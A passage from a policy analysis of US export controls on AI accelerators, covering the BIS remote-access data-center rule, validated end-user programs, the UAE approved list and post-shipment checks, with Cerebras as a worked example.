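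An operator may also hesitate to apply for a license because the application would describe what it has been doing. If a Chinese company has been using more than half of the operator's compute, BIS holds that the original shipment already needed a license under the 2023 requirement. By applying, the operator and its supplier would be admitting to a possible violation.

### An operator in Japan

Suppose a Japanese data-center company orders 30 CS-4 systems, with a total TPP of 36,000,000. It will use some and rent the rest to a Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company. Japan is not one of the five countries for which BIS added a license requirement, and the buyer has no owners in a restricted country, so whether Cerebras needs a license depends on the remote user.

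Cerebras would have to ask the operator:

- who will use the systems, and who ultimately owns or controls each user;
- how many systems each restricted-country company will get, including any options to expand;
- how much compute such companies already receive at the site, on any maker's chips;
- whether the site shares workloads with other data centers;
- whether other customers train or provide models for restricted-country companies;
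- how the operator checks all this, and what records it can supply.

The table shows the result for several ways of dividing the machines, assuming the site has no other accelerators. It includes BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement, which applies when a company from a restricted country uses more than half of a data center's compute. The last row shows a smaller order of ten systems.

| Systems bought | Rented to the subsidiary | TPP rented | Share of compute | Is a license needed? |
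|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 9,600,000 | 27% | No |
| 30 | 10 | 12,000,000 | 33% | No, but with no margin for rounding |
| 30 | 11 | 13,200,000 | 37% | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 10 | 6 | 7,200,000 | 60% | Yes, under the 2023 requirement |

A small data center can therefore need a license for fewer machines than a large one. A maker that checked only the 12,000,000 threshold would miss the order in the last row.

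Older machines can also change the result. If the operator already rents 300 H100s to the subsidiary, they add about 4,750,000 TPP. The seventh CS-4 would then push the total over the threshold, instead of the eleventh.

Ownership also makes a large difference. If the subsidiary bought a single CS-4 for its own building, the 2023 license requirement would apply because its parent is Chinese. As a remote user, it can use eight or even ten without a license, provided that the operator has enough other users.

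Who needs the license, and who is liable for acting without one, depends on what each party knew and when:

| What happens | Who needs the license |
|---|---|
| The operator says before the sale that it will rent 12 systems to the subsidiary | Cerebras, before it ships |
| The operator refuses to say who will use the systems | Cerebras, unless it can resolve the doubt |
| The operator rents out eight systems as it said, then raises this to 12 a year later | The operator, before the increase |
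| The operator sells all the systems to another Japanese company, which rents 12 to the subsidiary | The new owner, before it rents them out |
| The operator always planned to rent out 12 but says eight | The operator, and Cerebras too if it ignored warning signs |

An option to expand makes the case less clear. If the subsidiary has the right to take four more systems after six months, Cerebras has to judge how likely the subsidiary is to take them. If the operator's business plan already included the extra income, Cerebras would find it hard to deny knowledge and should probably apply for a license at the start.

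Cerebras has some protection in the case of the later increase if it can show that it obtained the customer records, found no unresolved warning signs and gave the operator notice. BIS would then have little reason to hold Cerebras responsible for the operator's decision, though it might question whether the original answers were believable.

### The same machines in the maker's own data center

If Cerebras instead placed the 30 systems in its own data center in Japan, it would be both the exporter and the operator. BIS makes no exception for data centers that US companies run abroad, so the same threshold would apply. But Cerebras would not need another company's records to count the systems the subsidiary uses.

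Cerebras could also enforce the limit by capping the subsidiary's account at ten systems and refusing an eleventh until BIS granted a license. If the subsidiary's ownership changed, or another Chinese company opened an account, Cerebras could recalculate the total that day. After a sale, it would have to rely on the operator to do the same.

Hosting doesn't solve the problem of intermediaries. If the Singaporean developer rented machines directly from Cerebras, Cerebras would still have to find out whether the developer was working for a Chinese retailer. But it could ask the developer directly and make a truthful answer a condition of service.

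A host would also bear more of the liability. If it let the subsidiary exceed the threshold, it would have made the change of use itself and could hardly claim ignorance. A seller that had asked the right questions could be innocent in the same situation. Some makers may therefore prefer to sell machines abroad, even though hosting would give them much better control over the users.

The location of the data center matters even more. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover machines that stay in the United States. According to the National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover compute rented from a US data center. The subsidiary could apparently rent the same 12 systems in California without anyone needing a license under the rule. BIS may prefer this because US authorities can reach the operator more easily, but the Chinese company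 would get the same computing power.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that rented computing capacity was outside the EAR and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies relied on this advice for more than a decade. In Wiley's view, the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, and most cloud services remain outside the EAR.

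WilmerHale questions whether BIS can restrict remote access on its own authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of goods, software and technology. With this restriction, BIS appears to claim authority over a service, even when a foreign company provides it abroad.

Critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control foreign adversaries' cloud access to technologies such as AI chips. BIS argued for its passage, and Congress described it as an expansion of BIS's authority. The bill had some bipartisan support but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a new statute. The inference is reasonable, but an agency may also support a bill to settle doubts about a power it believes it already has.

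BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the 2023 requirement, which achieves much less if a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it isn't allowed to buy. This is a good argument for the policy, but it doesn't show that Congress gave BIS the power to adopt it.

The wording of section 744.24 gives BIS a better legal argument. The license covers shipping or transferring a machine, which BIS clearly regulates, and the planned remote use only determines when the supplier needs a license. Other BIS controls also depend on what a buyer will do with an item. On this view, BIS is regulating the sale of the accelerator, not the cloud service.

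That argument works well when a maker knows before shipping that a data center will serve a large Chinese customer. It is less convincing when an operator accepts a new tenant years later, since the machine neither moves nor changes hands. BIS can answer that the EAR already count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within the country. The argument is weakest for the 90-day requirement, which applies to services that have not changed.

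BIS claims that the 2023 requirement always covered the main remote user. According to the National Law Review, the requirement applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention compute delivered as a service. A company accused over a 2024 sale could respond that BIS's published advice at the time suggested the requirement did not cover remote users.

The checks that accelerator makers carry out before a sale seem to have the strongest legal basis. A court could reject BIS's authority over existing cloud services and still leave the seller's duties in place. The operator's duty to seek permission for later changes is more open to legal challenge, and without it there would once again be nobody responsible for telling BIS about a new tenant.

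### Early reactions

The rule came shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following reports that advanced chips had been entering China, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). He later returned to the post. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The Chinese government objected that the rule was contrary to the consensus reached by the American and Chinese leaders.

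The US government may also have been divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act, which agencies rarely say about their own regulations. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all.

Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks quickly asked data-center clients in Southeast Asia to say who was using their chips and to prove that they complied with the rule. The Insider described these requests in *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, its Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. The banks focused on companies that buy chips to rent out. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

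The Singaporean bank OCBC has mostly financed data centers for large US cloud companies and foresees no serious problems. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them.

The banks' questions could make the seller's task easier. A data center that depends on loans has to answer its lender, so it can't plausibly tell the seller that it can't collect the same information. A bank can also ask again during the life of the loan and may be able to withhold further money. This would not help with a buyer that pays in cash, such as a well-funded subsidiary or an operator whose Chinese customer pays in advance.

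BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites. Makers of specialized accelerators also have reason to ask about shared inference machines, because a service that sells text by the token has no fixed number of chips per customer to report, as a GPU cloud often does.

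## Pre-approved buyers and validated end-user programs

A maker would have fewer questions to ask if the government had already vetted the buyer. BIS has tried several versions of this vetting. It examines a buyer once, adds it to a public list, and lets exporters ship it certain items without a separate license for each order. BIS calls such a buyer a validated end user (VEU).

### The general program

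BIS started the original program in 2007 and now calls it the general VEU authorization. It covers buyers only in China and India, according to BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. Participants in China may use the items only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes.

Few companies took part. The best-known participants were chip factories in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix. The factories could import US equipment without waiting for individual licenses.

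BIS removed three participants from the validated end-user program in December 2024, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). In August 2025 it announced the removal of three more, one Samsung factory and two owned by SK hynix. By then BIS was calling the program a "loophole" for a small group of foreign manufacturers, the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

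The three factories kept their status until 31 December 2025, about four months after the announcement. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS planned to license their existing operations but not expansion or better technology. A supplier counting on equipment sales for an expansion would have lost that business. BIS objected to the privilege itself, so a buyer can evidently lose its status without breaking any rule.

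### The data-center program of October 2024

In October 2024, BIS extended the program to data centers in countries where advanced AI chips could be exported only with a license, except countries under an arms embargo. An operator that accepted strict security and oversight would get its hardware faster and more predictably. The table draws on the regulation and on the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

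| Stage | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Application | The data center applied, or an exporter that wanted to supply it |
| Disclosure | Customers, ties to blacklisted organizations, security plans, network design and suppliers |
| Host government | It gave the United States assurances about safe and secure use |
| Decision | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided, with Commerce in the chair |
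| Shipments | Exporters could send most licensed items that the center needed, but no military, missile-technology or crime-control items |
| Reports | The operator reported to BIS every six months |
| Inspections | The operator agreed in advance to visits by US officials |
| Loss of status | BIS could change, suspend or revoke the approval, in whole or in part |

The applicant had to list its current and potential customers unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to describe how much compute each planned use would need, how it logged activity and, if it was a cloud provider, how it controlled its tenants' access. An operator that would not show a seller its customer list has less reason to refuse a government that can offer it years of easier supply.

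If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. Conditions could include a limit on the computing power the data center could provide to entities or countries of concern. Two years later, BIS imposed a similar limit on data centers everywhere abroad through section 744.24.

Before its first shipment, the exporter still had to obtain a certificate in which the buyer stated the end use and promised to comply with the program. It also had to tell the buyer in writing which items it was sending under the authorization. The buyer could move them only between its own approved sites, and needed separate permission to send them to another country.

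The half-yearly reports helped keep sellers' files current. Each report covered the hardware on site, when it had arrived, and how the center and each of its current customers were using the compute. Reports were due on 15 July and 15 January, so a customer that arrived on 1 July would first appear in the January report, six and a half months later. A customer that rented machines from August to October might never appear on the list of current customers, although the operator also had to report important changes promptly.

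Even with these gaps, BIS would have learned much more than a seller learns from a questionnaire at the time of the order. But the reports went to BIS, not to the maker.

### Universal and national status

BIS reorganized the data-center program in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies had almost free access, arms-embargoed countries had none, and those in between had a national limit on total computing power. The middle group included the United Arab Emirates, India, Israel and Poland.

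In place of the single data-center authorization, BIS created two, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes:

- Universal status was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. One approval would let a company build data centers around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries.
- National status was for companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It would cover particular locations, up to a set amount of compute.

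A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the allied group, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with 100 identical systems could therefore place up to 25 outside the group, but placing all 25 would require at least four countries.

BIS also wanted to account for data centers where different companies own the building, own the machines, guard the site, manage network security and use the compute. This arrangement is common for makers of specialized accelerators. If Cerebras puts its own machines in another company's building, an approval that covers only the building's owner leaves out the company that controls the accounts.

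Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that national status would give one company in the middle group access to more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its entire country. Companies without that status would have to compete for what remained of the national limit. The law firm advised applicants to reassess their business with arms-embargoed countries. A data center might therefore have turned away a large Chinese customer to improve its chances of approval, before any seller had asked about that customer.

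Companies generally had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, with basic security duties for approved data centers following in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, stating that the rule had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

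### Whether BIS approved any data center

BIS probably never approved a data center under any of these versions, but the evidence is indirect. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS promised to name each approved center and its locations in the EAR. The October 2024 version lasted little more than three months before the AI Diffusion Rule changed it, a short time for four departments to review an application and for a foreign government to negotiate assurances. When BIS decided in 2026 to give Abu Dhabi's G42 easier access to chips, it created a separate list instead of using the VEU program. Confirming that BIS approved none would require checking each edition of the VEU list from October 2024 to November 2026.

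The November 2026 rule abolished the data-center authorization, which Holland & Knight lists among the provisions that BIS removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. The general program for China and India appears to remain, but a maker can't use it to supply data centers in most of the countries where it might want to sell, such as Malaysia or Japan.

### The approved list for the United Arab Emirates

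BIS created the separate list on 10 July 2026 in a rule that also made other US exports to the UAE easier. An exporter still needs a license to send advanced chips and computers there unless the recipient and every end user are on the list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses that BIS must approve each recipient by name, although some press reports described such hardware as license-free for the whole country.

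The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) approves:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees;
- G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days and expires on 6 April 2027. By then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. BIS does not say what becoming a US company would involve. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it might also qualify for the exemption that lets US-headquartered companies receive chips in Malaysia and the other four high-risk countries.

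Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply, its compliance record, and US security and foreign policy interests. A third Abu Dhabi company, MGX, is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favorably on license applications that involve it.

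For a few months, the exemption for approved recipients had a weaker legal basis for the most powerful chips than for others. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, BIS wrote the exemption for 3A090.b chips into the regulation itself. For 3A090.a chips, which include Cerebras's wafers, BIS only stated in its introduction to the rule that it would not enforce the license requirement against approved recipients. The November 2026 rule created a new license requirement for the UAE with an exception for preapproved parties, so it appears to have closed this gap.

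Foreign policy strongly influenced who got onto the list. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for the US war against Iran and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. Neither trade nor military cooperation is evidence that G42 screens its customers well. Earlier administrations had feared that advanced chips would leak from the UAE to China. BIS responds that the country now has its own export controls and that a US export control officer works there. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right, but he runs one of the companies that benefit.

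### What Cerebras can ship to the Emirates

Cerebras was not on the list in July 2026. BIS may have added companies since, so an exporter would have to check the current list in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR.

The list also did not name MBZUAI, the university that was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025. MBZUAI could qualify only as a government agency. A university is not obviously one, and if MBZUAI depends on government grants, the exclusion for grantees may apply. Cerebras would be unwise to ship to MBZUAI without a license unless BIS had confirmed that it qualified.

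The table applies the July 2026 list to several ways of placing Cerebras systems in the UAE. It does not cover the separate requirements of part 744.

| Arrangement | Who receives and uses the systems | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| G42 buys the systems and runs them | G42 | No |
| G42 leases the systems and runs them | G42 | No |
| G42 buys the systems and Cerebras's staff run them | G42, with Cerebras as contractor | Probably not |
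| Oracle installs the systems in its own data center | Oracle | No |
| MBZUAI buys the systems for its campus | MBZUAI | Yes, unless it counts as a government agency |
| G42 buys the systems and delivers them to MBZUAI | MBZUAI | Yes, unless it counts as a government agency |
| Cerebras keeps the systems, runs them and rents out time | Cerebras | Yes |

Cerebras can therefore sell systems to G42 without a license, but it needs one to ship the same systems to a site it runs there itself. Renting space in a G42 building would probably not remove this requirement, because Cerebras would still be the company using the machines.

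In October 2025, Cerebras wanted 40 megawatts of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi and hoped to install machines in the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned complex of data centers, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025). Selling the machines to G42 would now involve less paperwork than hosting them, so the list gives Cerebras a reason to sell, even though it would then know less about the users.

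BIS's treatment of Malaysia makes the difference even harder to explain. Cerebras could apparently ship machines to its own data center there without a license, despite the high risk of diversion, because BIS exempts US-headquartered companies. In the UAE, BIS exempts only eight named US companies.

BIS could reply that it has not yet considered Cerebras as an operator in the UAE, and that a license application would let it do so. It could also point out that Cerebras can apply for a place on the list. If the 30-day limit holds, Cerebras would have to file one application and wait perhaps a few weeks. The gap therefore looks more like an oversight than a policy against hosting, but it affects every small US maker that BIS didn't think to include.

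MBZUAI might avoid the question by renting time on machines that G42 owns. G42's cloud customers would be remote users, not end users, so the requirement that every end user be on the list does not seem to cover them. BIS might object if G42 owned the machines in name only, for example if MBZUAI paid for them and had exclusive use of them.

The list may also change where G42 keeps its machines. According to Semafor, G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE in late 2024, largely because of the supercomputers it built with Cerebras. G42 can now import systems more easily. Any it installs in Abu Dhabi will fall under section 744.24, which doesn't apply to machines in the United States.

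### What a small maker gains

The main benefit is that one approval can serve many sellers. Under the VEU programs, applicants listed the items they wanted by control list entry. A data center approved for computers under 4A090 with Nvidia servers in mind might also have been able to receive a wafer-scale system, depending on the wording of BIS's letter. The UAE list is simpler, because approved buyers can receive advanced computing items from any maker. A small seller with no export lawyers can therefore benefit from vetting it could not do itself. The government can also consult intelligence that no seller has.

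Pre-approval also makes delivery dates easier to predict. A buyer that can get GPUs within weeks may be reluctant to wait months for a license to try an unfamiliar machine. If the buyer is on the list, the small maker can deliver as quickly as its larger rivals. BIS expects the UAE rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork, but those figures don't include the value of sales that would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

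The seller still has to screen customers, however. BIS states that a place on the UAE list does not override the requirements of part 744, which include the data-center rule. If Cerebras sells systems to G42, it must obtain records of the checks G42 runs on its own customers, even though BIS has approved G42. The government's vetting replaces the license application, but the maker must still find out who will use the machines remotely, which is the hardest part of the investigation.

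BIS has good reason to keep this duty, because G42 could sign a large Chinese customer at any time after BIS approved it in July 2026. A maker that ships in January can get more recent information by asking for it. BIS could reduce the duplication by collecting G42's customer records itself and telling sellers whether they can proceed. Under the 2024 data-center program, BIS would have received the customer lists but had no duty to warn sellers about them.

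### Slow entry and large buyers

Getting approved takes time and staff. For data-center VEU status, an operator needed security plans that met US government standards, and its national government had to negotiate with two US departments. A large company can ask its government for this help, but a hospital group that wants two inference systems has little chance of getting it.

The first companies on the UAE list reflect this. Eight are among the largest US technology companies, and the government backing the two Emirati companies had lobbied for years. The US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, and even these companies waited another 14 months for license-free access.

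Buyers on a list have a commercial advantage, although others can still receive machines under individual licenses. If G42 can take delivery in weeks while a smaller Emirati company waits for a license, the smaller company may give up on buying and rent from G42 instead. Still, under the VEU regulation, a failed application creates no new license requirement and doesn't bar later licenses. It also makes sense for officials to concentrate on the companies that will buy the most compute.

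Cerebras would probably benefit from pre-approval of buyers, at least as a seller. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all have agreements with it, and all are on the UAE list. A maker that sells mainly to universities and small companies would gain little. Cerebras would also become more dependent on a few large customers, which it already finds hard to refuse.

### How an approval goes out of date

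An approval reflects the buyer as it was when officials reviewed it. When BIS removed two SK hynix factories from the VEU list in August 2025, the one in Dalian was still listed under the name of its previous owner, Intel. BIS may well have known about the change and reviewed the new owner, but an exporter looking up the name could not have told whether it had.

The VEU regulation requires participants to promptly report any important change to the information they gave BIS. This works as long as the participant is honest and recognizes that the change is important. Periodic reports and inspections give BIS a way to check. The published UAE rule, by contrast, does not require G42 to submit customer lists every six months or accept visits to stay on the list, although the two governments may have agreed on such terms elsewhere.

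The UAE rule relies instead on an early expiry date, so BIS must review G42 and Core42 again within nine months unless they become US companies. But a seller can't count on the status for long. Suppose G42 orders 20 systems in January 2027, with ten due in March and ten in May. Cerebras can ship the first ten without a license. If G42's approval has lapsed by May, Cerebras will need a license for the other ten, even though the buyer, the building and the machines are the same. Cerebras would be wise to apply for that license in January or make the second delivery conditional on G42 still being approved.

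Regular reports seem better than a short expiry date. They would let BIS learn of a new customer within months and still allow the buyer and its suppliers to plan several years ahead. BIS wrote regular reporting into its regulations in 2024, and could require the same reports from the companies on the UAE list when it decides whether to renew G42's approval.

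## Checks after delivery

A buyer's reports are more useful if someone can check them against the machines. BIS does this through end-use checks, in which officials visit the site. A maker can also send its own staff, or learn something from the machine's chips, software and need for repairs.

### How an official check works

Officials carry out a pre-license check before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification after the item arrives. In the year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers, whom BIS stations at US embassies and consulates, did about 88% of these checks. Special agents travel from the United States to do other checks, according to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015).

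Government staff whose main job is to promote US exports carry out some of the checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that such an employee might introduce a firearms distributor to US sellers and later have to inspect that distributor. The same conflict of interest could arise with AI hardware, since the US government also wants it sold abroad.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which deals with checks related to Russia and Belarus, gives the steps:

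1. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit.
3. The officer goes to the site, confirms that the item is there and that the company is using it as declared, and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor confirms or changes.
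5. If the rating is poor, the specialist puts the company on a watch list and may start an investigation.

A favorable rating means that the user is complying with the license and the regulations. An unfavorable one means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as a missing item. The officer recommends "unverified" if they can't complete the check, for example because the company won't cooperate or can't be found.

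The choice of sites depends heavily on the specialist. Of the eight the auditors interviewed, one looked at shipments from the past 12 months and another looked back up to five years. Most did not mention using BIS's own list of priorities, and one did not know of it. They searched millions of shipping records by hand, with spreadsheets. A specialist who searched for the names of well-known GPUs could easily miss a wafer-scale system, so searching by control-list entry would be safer for unusual machines.

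### Results and staff

The most recent detailed results come from the same audit. Officers carried out 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

Almost 20% of the checks had a result other than favorable, which BIS cites as evidence that they work. In more than two thirds of those cases, the officer couldn't establish what had happened. Specialists had also picked the shipments because they seemed suspicious, so the rate is a poor guide to how many AI machines have been diverted.

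Poor results did not always lead to action. The specialists never added 15 of the 94 unverified parties to the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. BIS could find no documents for seven of the 157 checks the auditors examined, not even the officer's report of the visit.

BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports, according to figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors. Another 76 stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year.

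The ratio of checks to exports understates the coverage. BIS points out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as crops, carry little risk. Missed checks matter more for expensive machines, however. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, roughly the price of one or two Cerebras systems.

BIS has few inspectors, though the number is growing. It had 11 export control officers abroad during the Russia audit period and 12 in June 2025, when its head asked Congress for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By its fiscal 2027 budget request, it had 25 and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. If 12 officers did 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, each averaged about 135, or more than one every two working days. With 25 officers, the average would have been about 65.

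BIS has also had few officers in the places where AI chips are most likely to go missing. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked the money to do enough checks in countries where traders were re-exporting chips to Russia. The new posts could help, depending on where BIS puts them.

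Checking a small maker's machines would take little of this capacity. If Cerebras ships about 300 systems a year, mostly in clusters, they are probably at no more than a few dozen foreign sites, and one officer could visit them all within a year. The obstacle is that BIS has not decided how many risky shipments to check. The auditors asked it to do so, but BIS declined because officers might rush their checks to meet a target.

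### When an inspector can't get in

US officials have no general right to enter a data center in another country. Buyers in the validated end-user program for data centers would have agreed to inspections in advance, but other buyers may not have, and their governments may object.

BIS can respond to a refused check by restricting future sales. It first puts the company on the Unverified List. US exporters then cannot use license exceptions to supply the company and must obtain a statement from it for other shipments. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* notes that BIS doesn't need to find any wrongdoing to do this. The restrictions also hurt the exporter, which may have had no part in the refusal.

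Since October 2022, BIS has had deadlines for these steps. According to JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, BIS starts the process of listing the company if a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request. If the host government is preventing the check and another 60 days pass, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List, which generally means a license is needed to supply it with anything subject to US export rules.

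A buyer whose government blocks a visit can therefore keep using its machines for at least four months before the heavier penalty becomes likely, and even that penalty doesn't switch them off. The penalty should worry a data-center company that orders new hardware every year, but it matters less to a buyer that needs only one cluster. A seller could make later deliveries depend on a completed visit, so that a buyer of 20 systems receives ten, lets an inspector count them, and then receives the rest.

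### The precedent of high-performance computers

The United States has tried to keep track of whole machines before. In the 1990s, US companies sold large computers to foreign businesses and research institutes, and officials feared that some would be used to help design nuclear weapons or missiles. The defense act for fiscal 1998 required the Commerce Department to verify, after shipment, every computer above a set speed sent to any of about 50 countries of concern.

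GAO reported in 1998 that officials could use post-shipment visits to establish where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that some countries did not allow the visits. In a wider review of post-shipment checks in 2004, GAO found that officials often did not check whether buyers were complying with license conditions, and often lacked the technical training to judge. It also found that some buyers did not know what the conditions were.

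The original speed limit of 2,000 million operations per second also became outdated. Ordinary business servers soon exceeded it, and successive administrations raised the limits several times. The data-center rule's threshold could become outdated too, since it already takes far fewer CS-4 systems than CS-3s to exceed it.

One part of the old system is still in force. An exporter applying for a license to send a high-performance computer to certain countries must include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*. The plan is also required for components that upgrade a computer already installed there. BIS can attach conditions to the license, including guards, logs of the computer's use, and cooperation with inspections by US officials or the exporter.

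The EAR do not automatically require the plan for wafer-scale systems, because they measure computers by "adjusted peak performance", which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI accelerators mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so a machine can be among the fastest in the world for AI and still score close to zero. To require a plan for these systems, BIS would have to extend the requirement to computers under 4A090 or make a plan a condition of each license.

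| Feature of the older controls | Use for a wafer-scale system |
|---|---|
| Plan signed by the end user | Good if the buyer runs its own work; a data center would also have to bind its tenants |
| Plan for upgrades as well as new machines | Good, because customers add systems to a cluster over time |
| A visit to every machine | Practical, because there are few machines and each needs special power and cooling |
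| Logs of use | Useful for finding remote users, but the operator keeps the logs |
| Fixed speed limit | Needs regular revision |

An inspector who checks every machine is much more likely to find that some are missing than one who checks a sample. Suppose two of a buyer's 20 systems are missing. An inspector who picks five serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those systems has a 45% chance of finding that at least one is gone. Checking all 20 raises the chance to 100% and adds perhaps an hour to the visit. A full count would take far more work in a data center with 10,000 separate GPU cards.

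The inspector also needs a reliable number to compare the count with. For the most powerful chips and the computers that contain them, BIS now requires a purchase order with each license application and generally limits the license to the quantity ordered. If a sale needs no license, BIS has no such figure, so the inspector would have to get it from the seller.

### Checks by the seller

A maker's own staff know its machines far better than a government inspector, who may also inspect unrelated goods such as firearms. They can recognize a system that isn't running or has parts missing, and they often have to visit the customer anyway. But they have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to sell the customer more machines.

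The largest recent case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a US company that builds them with other companies' chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in United States v. Liaw with conspiring to unlawfully send $2.5 billion of these servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, lists no company among the defendants.

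These are prosecutors' allegations in an indictment, although BIS's summary of the year describes the servers' route as if a court had established it and calls the case "the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever." If the charges are false, the case provides little evidence about Super Micro's checks.

If the allegations are true, servers worth billions of dollars went to customers whom the company's controls should have stopped. At Cerebras's apparent price of about $1.2 million per system, the same sum would buy some 2,000 machines, or about seven times its 2025 shipments. A compliance department is unlikely to overlook that many by accident. The weakness in the alleged case would be that a senior executive had both an interest in the sales and authority over people who might have questioned them. A small maker is more exposed to this, since the same few managers may negotiate the sale,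 plan the installation and approve the buyer. Its inspectors should at least report to the board or an outside auditor, not to the head of sales.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around the restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. Neither the existence of the investigation nor Nvidia's reply establishes whether chips were diverted.

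Even if Nvidia's answer is entirely correct, it does not establish who uses the chips, which is harder to check. An inspector can count every chip in a data center and find none missing while a company in another country uses them over the network. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller's visit therefore needs to cover the operator's customer records as well as its machines.

Data center employees may know who the real customer is, which an outsider would struggle to discover. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House of Representatives had yet to vote on the bill.

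BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for selling to a company on the Entity List. A tip that led to a fine of that size would earn a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. Paying for tips could be the cheapest way for the government to learn about remote users, though it is less promising where the data center's staff don't know whom their tenants work for.

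### Tools that work between visits

A visit shows a maker only what is true that day. In the months between visits, makers can learn more through location verification in the chip, telemetry (regular technical reports that a machine sends to its maker), and control over updates, repairs and parts. The table compares these methods with a visit.

| | Location | User | Workload | Isolated site |
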